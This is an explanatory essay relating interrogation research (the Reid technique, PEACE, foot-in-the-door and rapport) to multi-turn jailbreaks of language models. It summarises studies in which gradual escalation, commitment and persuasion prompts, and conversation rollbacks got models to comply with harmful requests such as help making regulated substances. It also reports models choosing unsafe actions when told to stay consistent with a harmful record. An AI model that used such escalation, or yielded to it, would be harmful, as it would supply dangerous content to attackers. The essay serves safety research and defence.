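# Interrogation science and multi-turn manipulation of language models

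## What interrogation research studies, and how a model is steered across a conversation

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, like those for help with weapons or fraud. But a model may refuse a request made outright and grant it ten messages later, once the conversation has led up to it. Interrogators have long worked with a similar change in suspects, who may deny everything in the first hour and give a full account, or sign a confession, in the sixth. Researchers in interrogation science, which uses experiments and field studies to examine how questioning affects what people disclose and whether it is true, have measured which techniques bring that change about. Attackers now use similar techniques on models. It is not yet clear how much of the research on people, including how they resist, applies to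 models.

Some models are much more likely to comply with harmful requests over several turns than in response to a single prompt. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed commercial models for the technology company Cisco, once with single prompts and once with attackers who could adapt over several turns. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which a judge (usually another language model) finds that the model complied. The rate rose from 2.74% with single prompts to 24.68% over several turns for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from 2.19% to 11.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It fell for all three of Amazon's Nova models, by almost 35 percentage points for Nova Lite, so a longer conversation does not favor the attacker against every model. The models were tested without the instructions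 and content filters that a finished product adds.

### Two families of questioning

Accusatorial interrogation presumes guilt and presses for a confession. Its best-known form is the Reid technique, which John Reid, a polygraph expert and former Chicago police officer, developed in the 1950s. *Custodial Interrogations* (Neuman and Salinas-Serrano, 2005) sets out the psychological theory behind it. Lying makes most people anxious because they grew up learning that it is wrong. Confessing has material consequences, such as prison, and personal ones, such as shame. On this theory, a suspect confesses when those consequences seem better than the anxiety of continuing to lie. The interrogator therefore uses minimization, which means presenting the act as understandable or minor, to make the consequences of confessing seem milder. The interrogator also uses maximization, which means exaggerating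 the evidence and the seriousness of the offense, to make the suspect more anxious about continuing to lie. Both tactics change only what the suspect expects to happen after a confession.

An information-gathering interview seeks a full and accurate account through open questions and rapport, a working relationship of trust and cooperation between questioner and source. The standard example is PEACE, which British police adopted in the early 1990s after a series of wrongful convictions. The letters stand for planning and preparation, engaging the person and explaining the ground rules, obtaining an account, closure, and evaluation. The interviewer lets the person tell the whole story without interruption before raising any evidence that contradicts it. Catlin, Wilson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* that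 the same framework applies to witnesses and suspects, whether or not they cooperate.

The United States came to the second family late, after reviewing its own use of coercion. Following the attacks of September 2001, the CIA held terrorism suspects in secret detention centers and used physical and psychological abuse to question them. In 2006 the Intelligence Science Board, a government advisory body, reviewed these methods together with the lawful accusatorial ones and found that neither had been scientifically evaluated. President Obama set up a task force on interrogation in January 2009. That August, according to the Department of Justice's *Special Task Force on Interrogations and Transfer Policies Issues Its Recommendations* (2009), the task force proposed a High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group (HIG) within the FBI and a scientific program to compare interrogation techniques. The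 research began in March 2010. In *Developing an Evidence-Based Perspective on Interrogation*, Meissner, Surmon-Bohr and colleagues estimate that the program spent more than $15 million on over 100 projects in its first seven years, and count more than 120 publications.

Much of the modern evidence on interrogation comes from this program. The High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group (2016) reviewed the science and concluded that non-coercive, rapport-based methods work best for obtaining accurate information. But the group had partly paid for the research it reviewed, and most of the findings come from laboratories because a Defense Department rule forbids research on detainees, even by observation. The field evidence is mostly from police work.

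The information-gathering family also uses influence tactics. For a subject who refuses to engage, the High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group lists appeals to reciprocity and consistency, and the foot-in-the-door technique, in which the questioner gets agreement to a small request to make agreement to a larger one more likely. It also describes a friendly, storytelling style of conversation that draws out details without the subject noticing. The two families differ in their assumptions and aims, but both try to influence a reluctant person, and some of the gentler tactics are closer to what attackers do with language models than anything in the Reid manual.

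### Disclosing, complying and accepting a falsehood

To say an interrogation "worked" can mean at least three things. The person may have disclosed true information they meant to withhold. They may have complied with a request, for example by agreeing to talk or signing a statement. Or they may have accepted a false statement, either by asserting it to end the pressure or by coming to believe it.

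Anyone who signs a confession has complied, whether they are guilty and have disclosed something true or are innocent and have affirmed something false. Catlin and colleagues recount the case of Medell Banks, an American who, after days of intense interrogation, confessed that his estranged wife's baby had been born alive and was buried near his property. Doctors later established that she could not have been pregnant. Counting confessions alone would make that interrogation a success. In the 29 experiments in their review, researchers avoid this problem by using mock suspects whose guilt or innocence they know, so they can count true and false confessions separately. Accusatorial methods produced more false confessions.

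A criminal investigator often wants a statement for use in court, while an intelligence officer wants information about past or future events and may have no interest in a confession. Meissner and colleagues argue that the same processes produce cooperation in both settings. That is plausible, but researchers record different outcomes in the two settings, and a technique can do well on one outcome and badly on another.

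Jailbreaking a model means getting it to give content that its developers trained it to refuse. It most resembles compliance, because the judge in a jailbreak test checks whether the reply does what was requested. It also involves some disclosure, since the reply may contain accurate knowledge that the model took in during training. But a judge who scores only whether the reply meets the request will count a fluent, wrong answer as a success, much as a tally of signatures would count Banks's confession. Accepting a falsehood is mostly an intermediate step, when a model goes along with a claim about who the user is or what the answer is for.

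Experiments on whether people grant requests are fairly direct comparisons for steering a model across a conversation. Experiments on how many accurate details a witness recalls are much less relevant, because a model that refuses usually has the information.

### How a conversation reaches the model

A chat model does not hold a conversation in its head between messages. Each time the user writes, the software passes the model the new message together with the conversation history, meaning all earlier messages and replies, and the model produces its next reply from the whole of that text. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing attacks under equal conditions, write this as

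r_t = M(q_t | H_(t−1))

where q_t is the user's message at turn t, r_t is the reply, M is the model and H_(t−1) is the history before that turn. Once the reply is finished, the software adds the new pair to the history:

H_t = H_(t−1) ∪ {(q_t, r_t)}

At the first turn, the history is empty apart from any instructions from the service's operator. By the tenth, it also holds nine user messages and nine replies. The model M stays the same throughout, because an ordinary conversation does not retrain it. If a model refuses a request at turn one and agrees to the same request at turn ten, the difference must come from the history or from chance, since models normally pick their words with some randomness and can answer the same input differently.

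The model's own replies are part of the conversation history. An attacker cannot write them directly, but can choose early questions that will elicit useful ones. If the model accepts a premise at turn three, that reply is part of its input at turn four and every later turn.

The earlier turns of a conversation can greatly change how often a model complies with a fixed request, and the direction of the change can differ between models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave nine models identical final requests and varied only what came before. The 60 requests were mild, each asking for a single negative opinion about a class of real institutions. Anthropic's Opus 5 complied 29.3% of the time when the request stood alone, 10.8% when a harmless factual question on the same topic came first, and 65.8% when the model had just refused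 a larger version of the same request. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro complied 24.7% of the time when the request stood alone, 0.7% after the factual question, and 1.7% after the refusal. Jordan repeated the experiment with requests from public benchmarks that the models had themselves refused in some trials, mostly requests for something usable such as instructions or code. No model became significantly more compliant, so the experiment does not show that dangerous content is as easy to elicit this way.

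A multi-turn jailbreak is a series of messages that uses a model's dependence on the conversation history to get content that the model would refuse if asked directly. In *SoK*, a systematization of such attacks, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) define success formally. A judge scores the outcome after each turn, and the attack succeeds at the first turn where the score reaches a set threshold, within a limit of N turns. Each added turn gives the attacker another chance, so the cumulative success rate cannot fall as a conversation goes on.

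An attack's success rate need not rise evenly over a conversation. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety testing, ran five attack strategies against six models, using 200 harmful goals for each pairing, for a total of 6,000 runs of up to ten turns. Crescendo, which starts with innocent questions and gradually steers toward the harmful one, gained successes fairly steadily through the tenth turn. Another strategy had 39% of its successes within the first three turns, compared with the 30% expected from an even spread. Some multi-turn attacks therefore depend more on a slow build-up than others.

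Attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare, partly because the papers use different units. Zhang and colleagues count the harmful behaviors, out of 159, for which the attack got a satisfactory answer. Conley and Chang count individual attacks, and one conversation contains nearly five of these on average.

How much a defender can notice depends on how much of the conversation the safeguard examines. A single-message filter judges each message or reply on its own. A trajectory monitor scores the conversation so far, tracking how its content and direction change from turn to turn, and can stop it at any turn. Li and colleagues add a wider scope, in which the defender links several sessions, because an attacker can split a task into parts and ask for each part in a separate conversation. They conclude that safeguards confined to a single turn are structurally insufficient.

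That seems right for a filter that checks only the user's messages, since each may be harmless on its own. It is less obvious for a filter that checks the model's replies. In the simplest attacks, the harmful content arrives in one final reply, and a good enough filter could catch it there without knowing what came before. The case for following the whole conversation is strongest when the harm lies in several replies taken together, or when a defender wants to stop the conversation before the model writes the final reply. Either way, the defender's task is harder than that of the judge in an experiment, because the judge is given the attacker's goal, while a safeguard in a working product has to infer it.

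### How a suspect and a model differ

Hours of questioning tire a person, and ending the interview becomes a reward. A language model does not tire, because it computes its fiftieth reply with the same network as its first. A long conversation may still change what the model does, but any such effect comes from the text of the conversation.

A model also has no trial or retaliation to fear if it stops refusing. Neuman and Salinas-Serrano list five things that, according to the psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson, keep guilty people from confessing: legal punishment, loss of reputation, unwillingness to admit the act to themselves, the wish to keep it from family and friends, and fear of retaliation. Nearly all of these concern the person's life after the interview, whereas a model's refusal comes from its training. The Reid theory, which balances anxiety against consequences, therefore has no obvious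 counterpart in a model. Minimizing language might still work on a model, but for a different reason. For instance, the wording might make a request look more like those the model learned to grant.

By default, a model also has no memory of earlier sessions, although some products add one. Human interrogators rely on memory between sessions. The High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group advises teams to plan the end of each session to prepare for the next, by giving a summary that the subject can correct and outlining what will follow. When a model has no such memory, starting a new conversation removes both the cooperation the attacker had built up and any earlier signs that something was wrong.

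That trade usually favors the attacker, who can start again at will. An interrogator who reveals too much, or asks the crucial question too early, has to continue with a suspect who has heard it. In the attacks that Zhang and colleagues compare, the attacker can respond to a refusal by rewording the last message, rolling back to an earlier turn or starting over, and such restarts account for some of the success papers report. After a rollback, the refusal is no longer in the history, so the model's next reply cannot take it into account. Only a record the operator keeps outside the conversation would show the attempt.

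## Small requests that lead to larger ones

Social psychologists have studied the foot-in-the-door technique for sixty years. They have found a small but real effect in people but have not settled what causes it. Researchers have now measured a similar effect in language models, where it can be much larger, possibly for a simpler reason.

### The effect in people

The American psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the first experiments in 1966. In one, they telephoned housewives and asked whether a few men could come to the house and list all the products in it. About 22% agreed, compared with 53% of women who had answered some questions about soap a few days earlier. Familiarity with the caller might have explained the difference, so Freedman and Fraser added two more groups. About 33% of women who had agreed to answer questions but were never asked them agreed to the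 visit, as did about 28% of women who had only heard about the caller's organization. Neither rate was significantly above 22%, so doing the small favor seemed to matter more than being familiar with the caller.

In the other experiment, researchers asked homeowners to put a large billboard about careful driving in their front yard. Fewer than 17% agreed when this was the only request. Two weeks earlier, a different person had asked other homeowners to display a small sign or sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Among those asked to display the small safe-driving sign, 76% agreed to the billboard. In the other three groups, between 47% and 48% agreed, even when the small request had involved a different issue and a different kind of action. Each group had only 19 to 25 people, so the percentages are rough.

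Later research found a much weaker effect. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis, reported a correlation of .17 between making a small request first and getting agreement to the large one, even under the best conditions. If half of all participants comply, that means roughly 58% agree after a small request and 42% agree without one. The technique also required a prosocial topic, such as a charity or public safety.

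*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes a direct replication of Freedman and Fraser's original study in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003, starting with a small request raised compliance in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it made no significant difference in either country. According to the paper, no later study has found an effect as large as the original. These few null results suggest that the effect depends a good deal on time and place, though they do not outweigh the many positive ones.

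### Self-perception and the wish to be consistent

The most common explanation is self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem developed from 1967 onward. People often work out their own attitudes as an observer would, by looking at what they have done. Someone who signs a petition without pressure or payment may conclude that she is the kind of person who supports such causes, and the next request then fits her picture of herself. The other main explanation is a wish to be consistent. People who have taken a position find it uncomfortable or embarrassing to act against it, whether or not their view of themselves has changed.

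If people draw conclusions about themselves from their unforced acts, paying them should weaken the effect, because they can attribute the act to the money. Miron Zuckerman and colleagues tested this in 1979 by asking people to join a five-minute telephone discussion about pedestrian safety, offering half of them $1.50. Two days later another caller asked for a 25-minute interview. In the unpaid group 64.3% agreed, compared with 33.3% of the paid group and 45% of people who had received no earlier call. In 1987 Nancy Eisenberg and colleagues found a clear foot-in-the-door effect in ten- and eleven-year-olds but none in five- and six-year-olds, who cannot yet infer from their past behavior what they will do next. This result fits self-perception, but a wish for consistency would explain it about as well.

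Other results fit poorly with the self-perception explanation. Donald Gorassini and James Olson (1995) measured self-image and compliance in the same people. The small favor raised both on average, but the participants who came to see themselves as more helpful were no more likely to agree to the larger request. If self-perception were the cause, a first favor that took more effort should also have worked better, but *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* found no such relationship.

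In many of the experiments, days or weeks pass between the two requests. Participants grant and refuse plenty of other requests in that time, so it is also unclear why signing one petition should influence them more than all the others. This question does not arise for a language model within a single conversation, because its earlier agreement is still in the history word for word.

### From a small admission to a full one

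Interrogators also use small concessions to get larger ones. Late in a Reid interrogation, the interrogator asks a question with two answers, such as whether the suspect planned the act or did it on impulse. One answer sounds more forgivable, but both admit the act. When the suspect picks one, the interrogator asks for details, then for the whole story, and finally for a signed statement.

Unlike a favor, an admission is evidence against the person who makes it. A suspect who has admitted part of the story has less to protect by denying the rest, and so may confess fully after reweighing the consequences, without any change in self-image or wish to be consistent. The experiments on petitions and billboards therefore give only weak support to the interrogator's sequence. The support is weaker still if the effect depends on a prosocial topic, since few suspects would see confessing that way.

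No such calculation of costs applies to a model that has answered a mild question.

### Seven principles of persuasion, tested on three models

Attackers already use gradual escalation on models. In 2024, Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan described Crescendo, the attack that starts from innocent questions. In 2025, Zixuan Weng and colleagues published the Foot-In-The-Door attack, which succeeded 94% of the time on average against seven models of that period. But an attack changes many things at once, so a high success rate without a control group does not show that the small first request made the difference.

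In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, published in PNAS, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven principles of persuasion on three models that reason before answering: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The principles were authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof (evidence that others do the same) and unity (a shared identity). The psychologist Robert Cialdini, a member of the team, had set them out in earlier work on people.

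Every conversation ended with a request for help making a regulated substance. To avoid picking convenient examples, the team started from US government lists of controlled drugs and chemicals, sorted the entries by pharmacological category and ran a pilot on every candidate. They then drew one substance from each of six categories, using only substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. Three models, six substances, seven principles and two prompt versions make 252 combinations, and the team ran each 500 times, for 126,000 conversations.

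A language model graded each reply as no compliance, partial compliance (a reply that withheld key details) or full compliance. Its grades correlated at about .73 with those of two human raters. Overall, the principles raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19 of them.

Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, reported that a persuasive prompt more than doubled the odds of compliance, but the pooled rates give an odds ratio of about 1.9, slightly less than double. The compliance rate itself rose by a little under half.

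Commitment, the foot-in-the-door principle, produced the highest compliance. The user first asked about a related substance that the model was more likely to answer questions about, then made the real request. Compliance rose from 47% to 83%, or 36 percentage points, about twice the gap that a correlation of .17 implies in people. Unity had the next largest effect, while scarcity (54% to 63%) and reciprocity (24% to 31%) had much smaller ones. The average rise across the six principles other than commitment was about 12 points.

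Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles, because the size of each effect depended heavily on how they had worded the principle. Their results therefore don't establish that commitment is the strongest way to persuade a model. All seven of their control prompts led up to requests for the same six substances and used no persuasion principle, yet compliance ranged from 19% to 57% across them. Neutral differences in wording and setting thus moved compliance by as much as 38 points, slightly more than commitment did.

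The control for commitment also has a particular weakness. In the team's example, the control is the bare request, while the persuasive version includes an earlier exchange. The two conversations therefore differ in length and in how much related chemistry they contain, as well as in whether the model has already agreed to something. A better control would have included an earlier exchange without any concession. Jordan's harmless factual question was a control of this kind, and it made two leading models less compliant. The extra turn may therefore not have increased compliance here, but the design cannot rule out that it did.

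The choice of substances also limits the result. The team needed requests that the models sometimes granted, because an effect is hard to detect when models always refuse. The 36-point increase in compliance after an earlier small request may therefore not apply to requests that a model refuses every time.

*Call Me A Jerk*, a pilot study by Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), had found larger effects in 28,000 conversations with OpenAI's older GPT-4o mini. The researchers asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance, and the same seven principles raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. For insults, compliance rose from 19% in the control condition (10% in the paper's summary) to 100% when the researchers first got the model to use a milder insult. The team attributes the smaller effect in 2026 to models that reason before answering and to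 a harder request. Because the models and the request changed together, the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from better models.

### The same request with and without its history

A more direct test is to send the final message of an attack twice, once after the earlier turns and once alone. *Automating Deception* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2025) did this with 1,500 scenarios, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. GPT-5 generated the scenarios from fixed five-message scripts that start innocently and end with a harmful request. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the replies, with manual review of uncertain cases. Its verdicts matched those of human judges 98.0% of the time, but the human judges rejected about one in nine of the replies it counted as successful attacks.

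The table gives the attack success rates that Kumarappan and Mujoo measured, in percent.

| Model | Illegal activities, final message alone | Illegal activities, with history | Offensive content, final message alone | Offensive content, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7 | 33.5 | 88.0 | 97.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 59.4 | 73.8 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5 | 28.9 | 43.9 | 78.8 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6 | 24.1 | 78.8 | 68.2 |
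| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8 | 14.4 | 71.2 | 80.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For illegal activities, the conversation history raised the success rate against all five OpenAI models, by between 2.6 and 32.8 percentage points. GPT-4o Mini almost never complied with the final message alone, but it complied a third of the time after the four earlier turns. For offensive content, the final message alone succeeded between 71% and 88% of the time against the OpenAI models, and the history lowered the rate for two of them, so the success of those requests came mostly from the final message.

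Kumarappan and Mujoo attribute the contrast between the companies to different safety architectures and call Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly immune. Testing one Gemini model and one Claude model is weak support for those claims. Both models refused nearly everything in both conditions, so they resisted these scripts, but the results reveal little about how conversation history affects their responses to borderline requests. Later Gemini models did less well in other tests. Conley and Chang's adaptive attackers usually succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, and Meincke's team persuaded models including Gemini 3 Flash.

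The benchmark is also a loose version of foot-in-the-door. Its early messages are mostly informational questions that a model would answer for anyone, whereas the commitment prompts asked for a milder form of the forbidden content. The earlier turns could affect the model's final response because it has already cooperated, or simply because four turns of sober discussion make the last message look like research.

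### Consistency or precedent

A language model may answer a borderline question because an earlier answer set a precedent. Models learn by predicting how text continues, and a conversation in which the assistant has just answered one borderline question looks like one in which it will answer the next. This explanation is simpler than "commitment", which suggests that a model, having agreed once, tends to stay consistent with what it said. If the earlier answer works as an example, it should not matter who gave it.

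An experiment could separate self-perception from precedent by using a conversation in which a model grants an easy request and then receives a harder one. The researchers would keep the earlier answer word for word but attribute it to the user or to another AI. The effect should shrink if the model is staying consistent with itself, and remain if it is following a precedent. They would also replace the earlier agreement with an unrelated one, such as help with a recipe. Precedent would predict little effect, because a recipe is a poor example of answering a dangerous question. Self-perception would predict some, because unrelated favors do carry over in people. In Freedman and Fraser's study, nearly half of the homeowners whom a visitor had first asked to sign a petition about California's beauty later agreed to a billboard about driving.

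In experiments on opinions and question answering, researchers have changed who an earlier response is attributed to. A model that can see its first answer to a question tends to stick with it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), this tendency almost disappeared when researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. Precedent alone would not produce that result, because the answer was still in the prompt.

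In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) ran a fuller version with eight models and 78 moral dilemmas. They first recorded which position on a seven-point scale each model preferred. Then they put a different position in the prompt and described it as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. They counted the model as committed if it now gave the planted position a higher probability than the one it had originally preferred. GPT-4o committed 91% of the time when the position was attributed to GPT-4o itself, 44% when it was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. The effect depended mainly on the word "your". In a smaller test, removing only that word from the sentence lowered GPT-4o's rate from 80.6% to 13.3%.

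The effect was much smaller in newer models. In the five that Wang and Koch class as newer, the gap between crediting the model itself and crediting another AI ranged from 5 points for GPT-5.4 to 27 for Qwen-3.7-Max, compared with 31 to 74 in the three older models. The gap was in the same direction in every model.

Who was credited with the planted position mattered less once a model had adopted it. When the researchers restated that position and argued for the model's original preference, seven of the eight models kept the planted position 26% to 47% of the time, and Qwen-2.5 kept it 86% of the time. In the models with enough cases to compare, how the researchers had introduced the position made no significant difference to whether it lasted.

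These experiments support consistency over bare precedent as the explanation, at least in older models, but they do not show that a model wants to be consistent in the way a person might. Speakers in human writing usually agree with what they just said, and a model could learn to continue text the same way. Meincke and colleagues explain their own results similarly, adding that human raters may have reinforced the pattern by rewarding cooperative replies. The moral dilemmas also differ from a jailbreak because no answer to them is forbidden, whereas an attacker has to overcome a trained refusal. In addition, the model had not given the planted answer itself, but had only read text that attributed the answer to it.

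### What an earlier answer does inside a model

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, examined what happens when an earlier answer does stand in the model's own turn. The experiment used 22 models with public weights and 3,600 pairs of yes/no questions, each pair about a single subject, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong fixed the model's first answer as yes or no and measured its leaning on the second question in log-odds:

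ℓ = log p(Yes) − log p(No)

The effect of the first answer, which Armstrong calls the coupling, is then

κ(q₁, q₂) = ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = Yes) − ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = No)

where q₁ and q₂ are the two questions and a₁ is the fixed answer to q₁. A positive coupling means that an earlier yes makes a later yes more likely. The two conversations differ only in that one word, so the word must cause any difference in the second answer.

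The share of positive couplings ranged from 12% in one model to 100% in another, and it was below 50% in more than half of the models. If earlier agreement simply led to more agreement, nearly all couplings would be positive. Some negative couplings make sense, since a person who calls chess a sport has some reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But such logical relations cannot explain why the share of positive couplings in one small Qwen model rose from 12% to 81% when Armstrong replaced instructions to answer like a survey respondent with instructions to act as a helpful assistant. The questions and the logical relations between them stayed the same, and a stable drive toward consistency should not reverse when the model's assigned role changes.

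There is weak evidence of precedent in the models that had not gone through instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to behave as an assistant. Armstrong compared three of these base models with their tuned versions. Couplings were positive for 63%, 74% and 93% of pairs in the base models, and for 44%, 52% and 48% in the tuned ones. Models trained only on text may tend to repeat the last answer, and later training may interfere with that tendency, but three comparisons are too few to establish this.

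Armstrong also removed most of the effect by editing the model's internal activations. Each answer shifted these activations along a particular direction, and erasing a single direction shared across topics left at most 17% of the coupling in any model. In a few models, the erasure also changed many answers to questions asked alone, so the direction seems to encode some general leaning toward yes or no as well as the earlier answer. Armstrong used short survey questions and inserted answers, and did not vary who had given those answers. The results show that a model's own words affect its next answer even when nobody asks it to be consistent, but not how it would treat a harmful request after a mild one.

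### Harmful precedents and earlier refusals

*History Anchors* (2026) placed models in 100 scenarios where the record already contained three harmful steps, and asked them to choose the next action from four options. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe action. After the researchers added one sentence to the system prompt (the operator's instructions) asking for behavior consistent with the record, the same models chose an unsafe action 91% to 98% of the time.

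Precedent alone had no effect on these four models, and they showed no tendency to stay consistent without being told to. Explicitly instructing them to be consistent had a very large effect. That effect may reflect obedience to operators more than commitment, since developers train models to follow the system prompt. The findings also make the commitment result harder to explain, because Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the three models that Meincke's team persuaded, became only 14 percentage points more likely to choose an unsafe action when the consistency sentence was added.

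The easier answer in the commitment condition may have given the model more than an example or a position to defend. It added a page of relevant chemistry to the conversation, written in the tone of a helpful tutor, and may have made the next question look like a continuation of ordinary coursework. Attributing the same answer to someone else would preserve the chemistry, the tone and the resemblance to coursework. If compliance then stayed near 83%, self-perception and consistency would not be needed to explain it.

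If models follow precedent or stay consistent with their earlier positions, an initial refusal should make them more likely to refuse later. But in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models that had first refused became substantially more likely to comply as a simulated user persisted. The paper suggests that partial concessions along the way may have reinforced one another, though it acknowledges that its results do not show accumulated context to be the only cause.

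A defender may not need to know which explanation is right. Kumarappan and Mujoo propose "pretext stripping", in which the safety system re-evaluates the latest message without the conversation history. This would remove the precedent, the commitment and the chemistry. But it can do no better than the model does on the final message alone, and GPT-5's attack success rate on that message alone was still 28.9% for illegal activities. It also fails when the final message only asks the model to continue, because the harmful part of the request is in the discarded history.

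## Rapport and liking

Interrogators can also prepare for a difficult question by building rapport, since attention, respect and friendliness may make a reluctant person more willing to talk. In a survey that Meissner and colleagues describe, American police, military and federal interrogators endorsed building rapport more often than any other approach. Studies of real interviews mostly support this preference, but the evidence is stronger for attention and respect than for friendliness. Attackers who flatter a language model are relying on friendliness, the part of rapport with the weakest evidence in people.

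### What researchers count as rapport

Neequaye and Mac Giolla (2022), in *The Use of the Term Rapport in the Investigative Interviewing Literature*, collected 228 publications that discussed rapport in investigative interviews. Only 32 defined it, in 22 different ways. Fifteen of the definitions mention a positive interaction, five mention trust and two mention respect. Seven include a successful outcome, such as cooperation or useful information. Under those seven, the claim that rapport works is partly circular, so a study has to measure what the interviewer does separately from what the source discloses.

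Many researchers start from a 1990 model by Linda Tickle-Degnen and Robert Rosenthal, which divides rapport into mutual attention, positivity (warmth or liking) and coordination (how smoothly the exchange runs). *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Practitioner-Designed Science-Based Interviewing and Interrogation Course*, by Russano, Meissner and colleagues, uses a simpler division into relational and conversational rapport tactics. Relational tactics aim to create closeness and liking, for example by finding common ground, sharing personal details or giving praise. Conversational tactics show that the interviewer is listening and respects the other person's choices.

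### Four hundred interviews with terrorism suspects

Laurence Alison, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, led the best-known field research on conversational rapport. In *Why Tough Tactics Fail and Rapport Gets Results*, Alison, Alison and colleagues (2013) used a coding scheme called Observing Rapport-Based Interpersonal Techniques (ORBIT) to rate 418 video interviews, 288 hours in all, in which 58 police interrogators questioned terrorism suspects. Courts later convicted every suspect.

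Part of the scheme comes from motivational interviewing, a counseling method that helps clients find their own reasons to change. Raters scored five strategies:

- autonomy, or stressing that the suspect can choose whether to talk
- acceptance, or not judging the suspect
- adaptation, or following what the suspect says instead of a fixed agenda
- empathy
- evocation, or drawing out the suspect's own values and beliefs

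Raters also placed the interviewer's and suspect's behavior on a circle with two axes, one running from authoritative to passive and the other from challenging to cooperative. The behavior in each region of the circle has a helpful and a harmful version. An authoritative interviewer, for instance, can take charge or can become bossy and demanding. To measure the outcome, the raters scored how much information useful as evidence the suspect gave about capability, opportunity and motive, and about people, actions, places and times.

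Suspects behaved more constructively and disclosed more when interviewers used more of the five strategies. Even a little harmful behavior by the interviewer was associated with worse behavior from the suspect and less information. According to Meissner and colleagues, this version of rapport does not depend on liking, similarity or even mutual respect.

These findings are correlational. Alison's team fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several regressions together to test a proposed chain of influences, but such a model cannot establish the direction of influence. It is easier to be patient with a suspect who is already inclined to talk. The theory behind the circle predicts this, because it holds that either person's friendliness or hostility invites the same from the other.

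Hope, Alison and colleagues (2024), in *Time Sensitive Interviews with Suspects, Witnesses, and Informants*, illustrate acceptance and evocation with the 2021 police interview of Wayne Couzens, an officer later convicted of murdering Sarah Everard, who was still missing at the time. The interviewer spoke several times about her family's distress, and Couzens denied knowing her. When the interviewer said that police believed he was involved, Couzens admitted taking her but claimed that a gang had threatened his own family. The interviewer responded without judgment, and Couzens kept supplying details that police could check. Hope and colleagues suggest that the interviewer could then have acknowledged Couzens's professed concern for his family without endorsing it. This approach does not require warmth. A suspect who talks freely may still be lying, as Couzens was about the gang.

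### Attention and friendliness

In *The impact of rapport on intelligence yield*, Nunan, Stanier and colleagues (2020) coded 105 recorded telephone calls between seven English police handlers and seven informants. They counted each rapport behavior by the handler and each relevant detail from the informant. The number of details correlated strongly with the handler's attention (r = .83), but only weakly with coordination (r = .21) and positivity, or friendliness (r = .19). The correlation with positivity was not statistically significant.

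The correlation of .83 probably overstates the effect of attention. Handlers scored for attention when they acknowledged, paraphrased, summarized or probed what they heard, and an informant who says more gives them more to respond to. Longer calls also leave room for more rapport-building and more information, although call length alone should have raised the correlation for positivity too.

The result for positivity may be weak because these informants were already cooperating, and friendliness may have mattered earlier in the relationship. But Nunan and colleagues report that an earlier study of 82 interviews with suspects in sexual offense cases also found that attention and coordination were associated with useful information, while positivity was not.

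### Experiments and training courses

Experiments can show cause and effect more directly, but few have tested rapport on people who have a reason to stay silent. Palo Alto University's *The virtue of similarity* summarizes one from 2019 by Laure Brimbal and colleagues. Each of 116 students took a general knowledge test with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. The partner told the student about a difficult semester and later cheated. An interviewer then asked the student what had happened. The interviewer told some students that they seemed honest and accountable, and that the two of them were alike. With others, the interviewer contrasted the student's honesty with the partner's behavior. A third group heard both messages, and a control group heard neither.

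Stressing similarity increased the rapport that students reported. Students who felt more rapport were more willing to cooperate, and those who cooperated gave more information. Criticizing the partner reduced the information students gave, especially if they felt sorry for her. The researchers measured rapport and cooperation but did not assign them, so of the steps from similarity to information, the experiment directly supports only the first, that similarity increases rapport. The control group also had no small talk, which may account for some of the difference.

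Training studies test whether interviewers can learn these skills and whether learning them helps. In *Evaluating the benefits of a rapport-based approach to investigative interviews*, Brimbal, Meissner and colleagues (2021) trained 67 investigators, who interviewed 125 semi-cooperative volunteers before and after the course. The investigators used more rapport tactics afterward. Interviewees who experienced more of these tactics reported more rapport and trust, which in turn were linked to more cooperation and disclosure. These links again come from a structural equation model.

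The results with real suspects were weaker. Russano and colleagues compared 149 suspect interviews that 43 investigators conducted before and after a five-day course. The investigators' use of relational tactics increased by 0.39 standard deviations, while their use of conversational tactics barely changed (0.06). Suspects' cooperation did not change, and the rate of admissions stayed about the same. Disclosure rose by 0.13 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The study had so few interviews, and no untrained group for comparison, that it could have missed a modest benefit.

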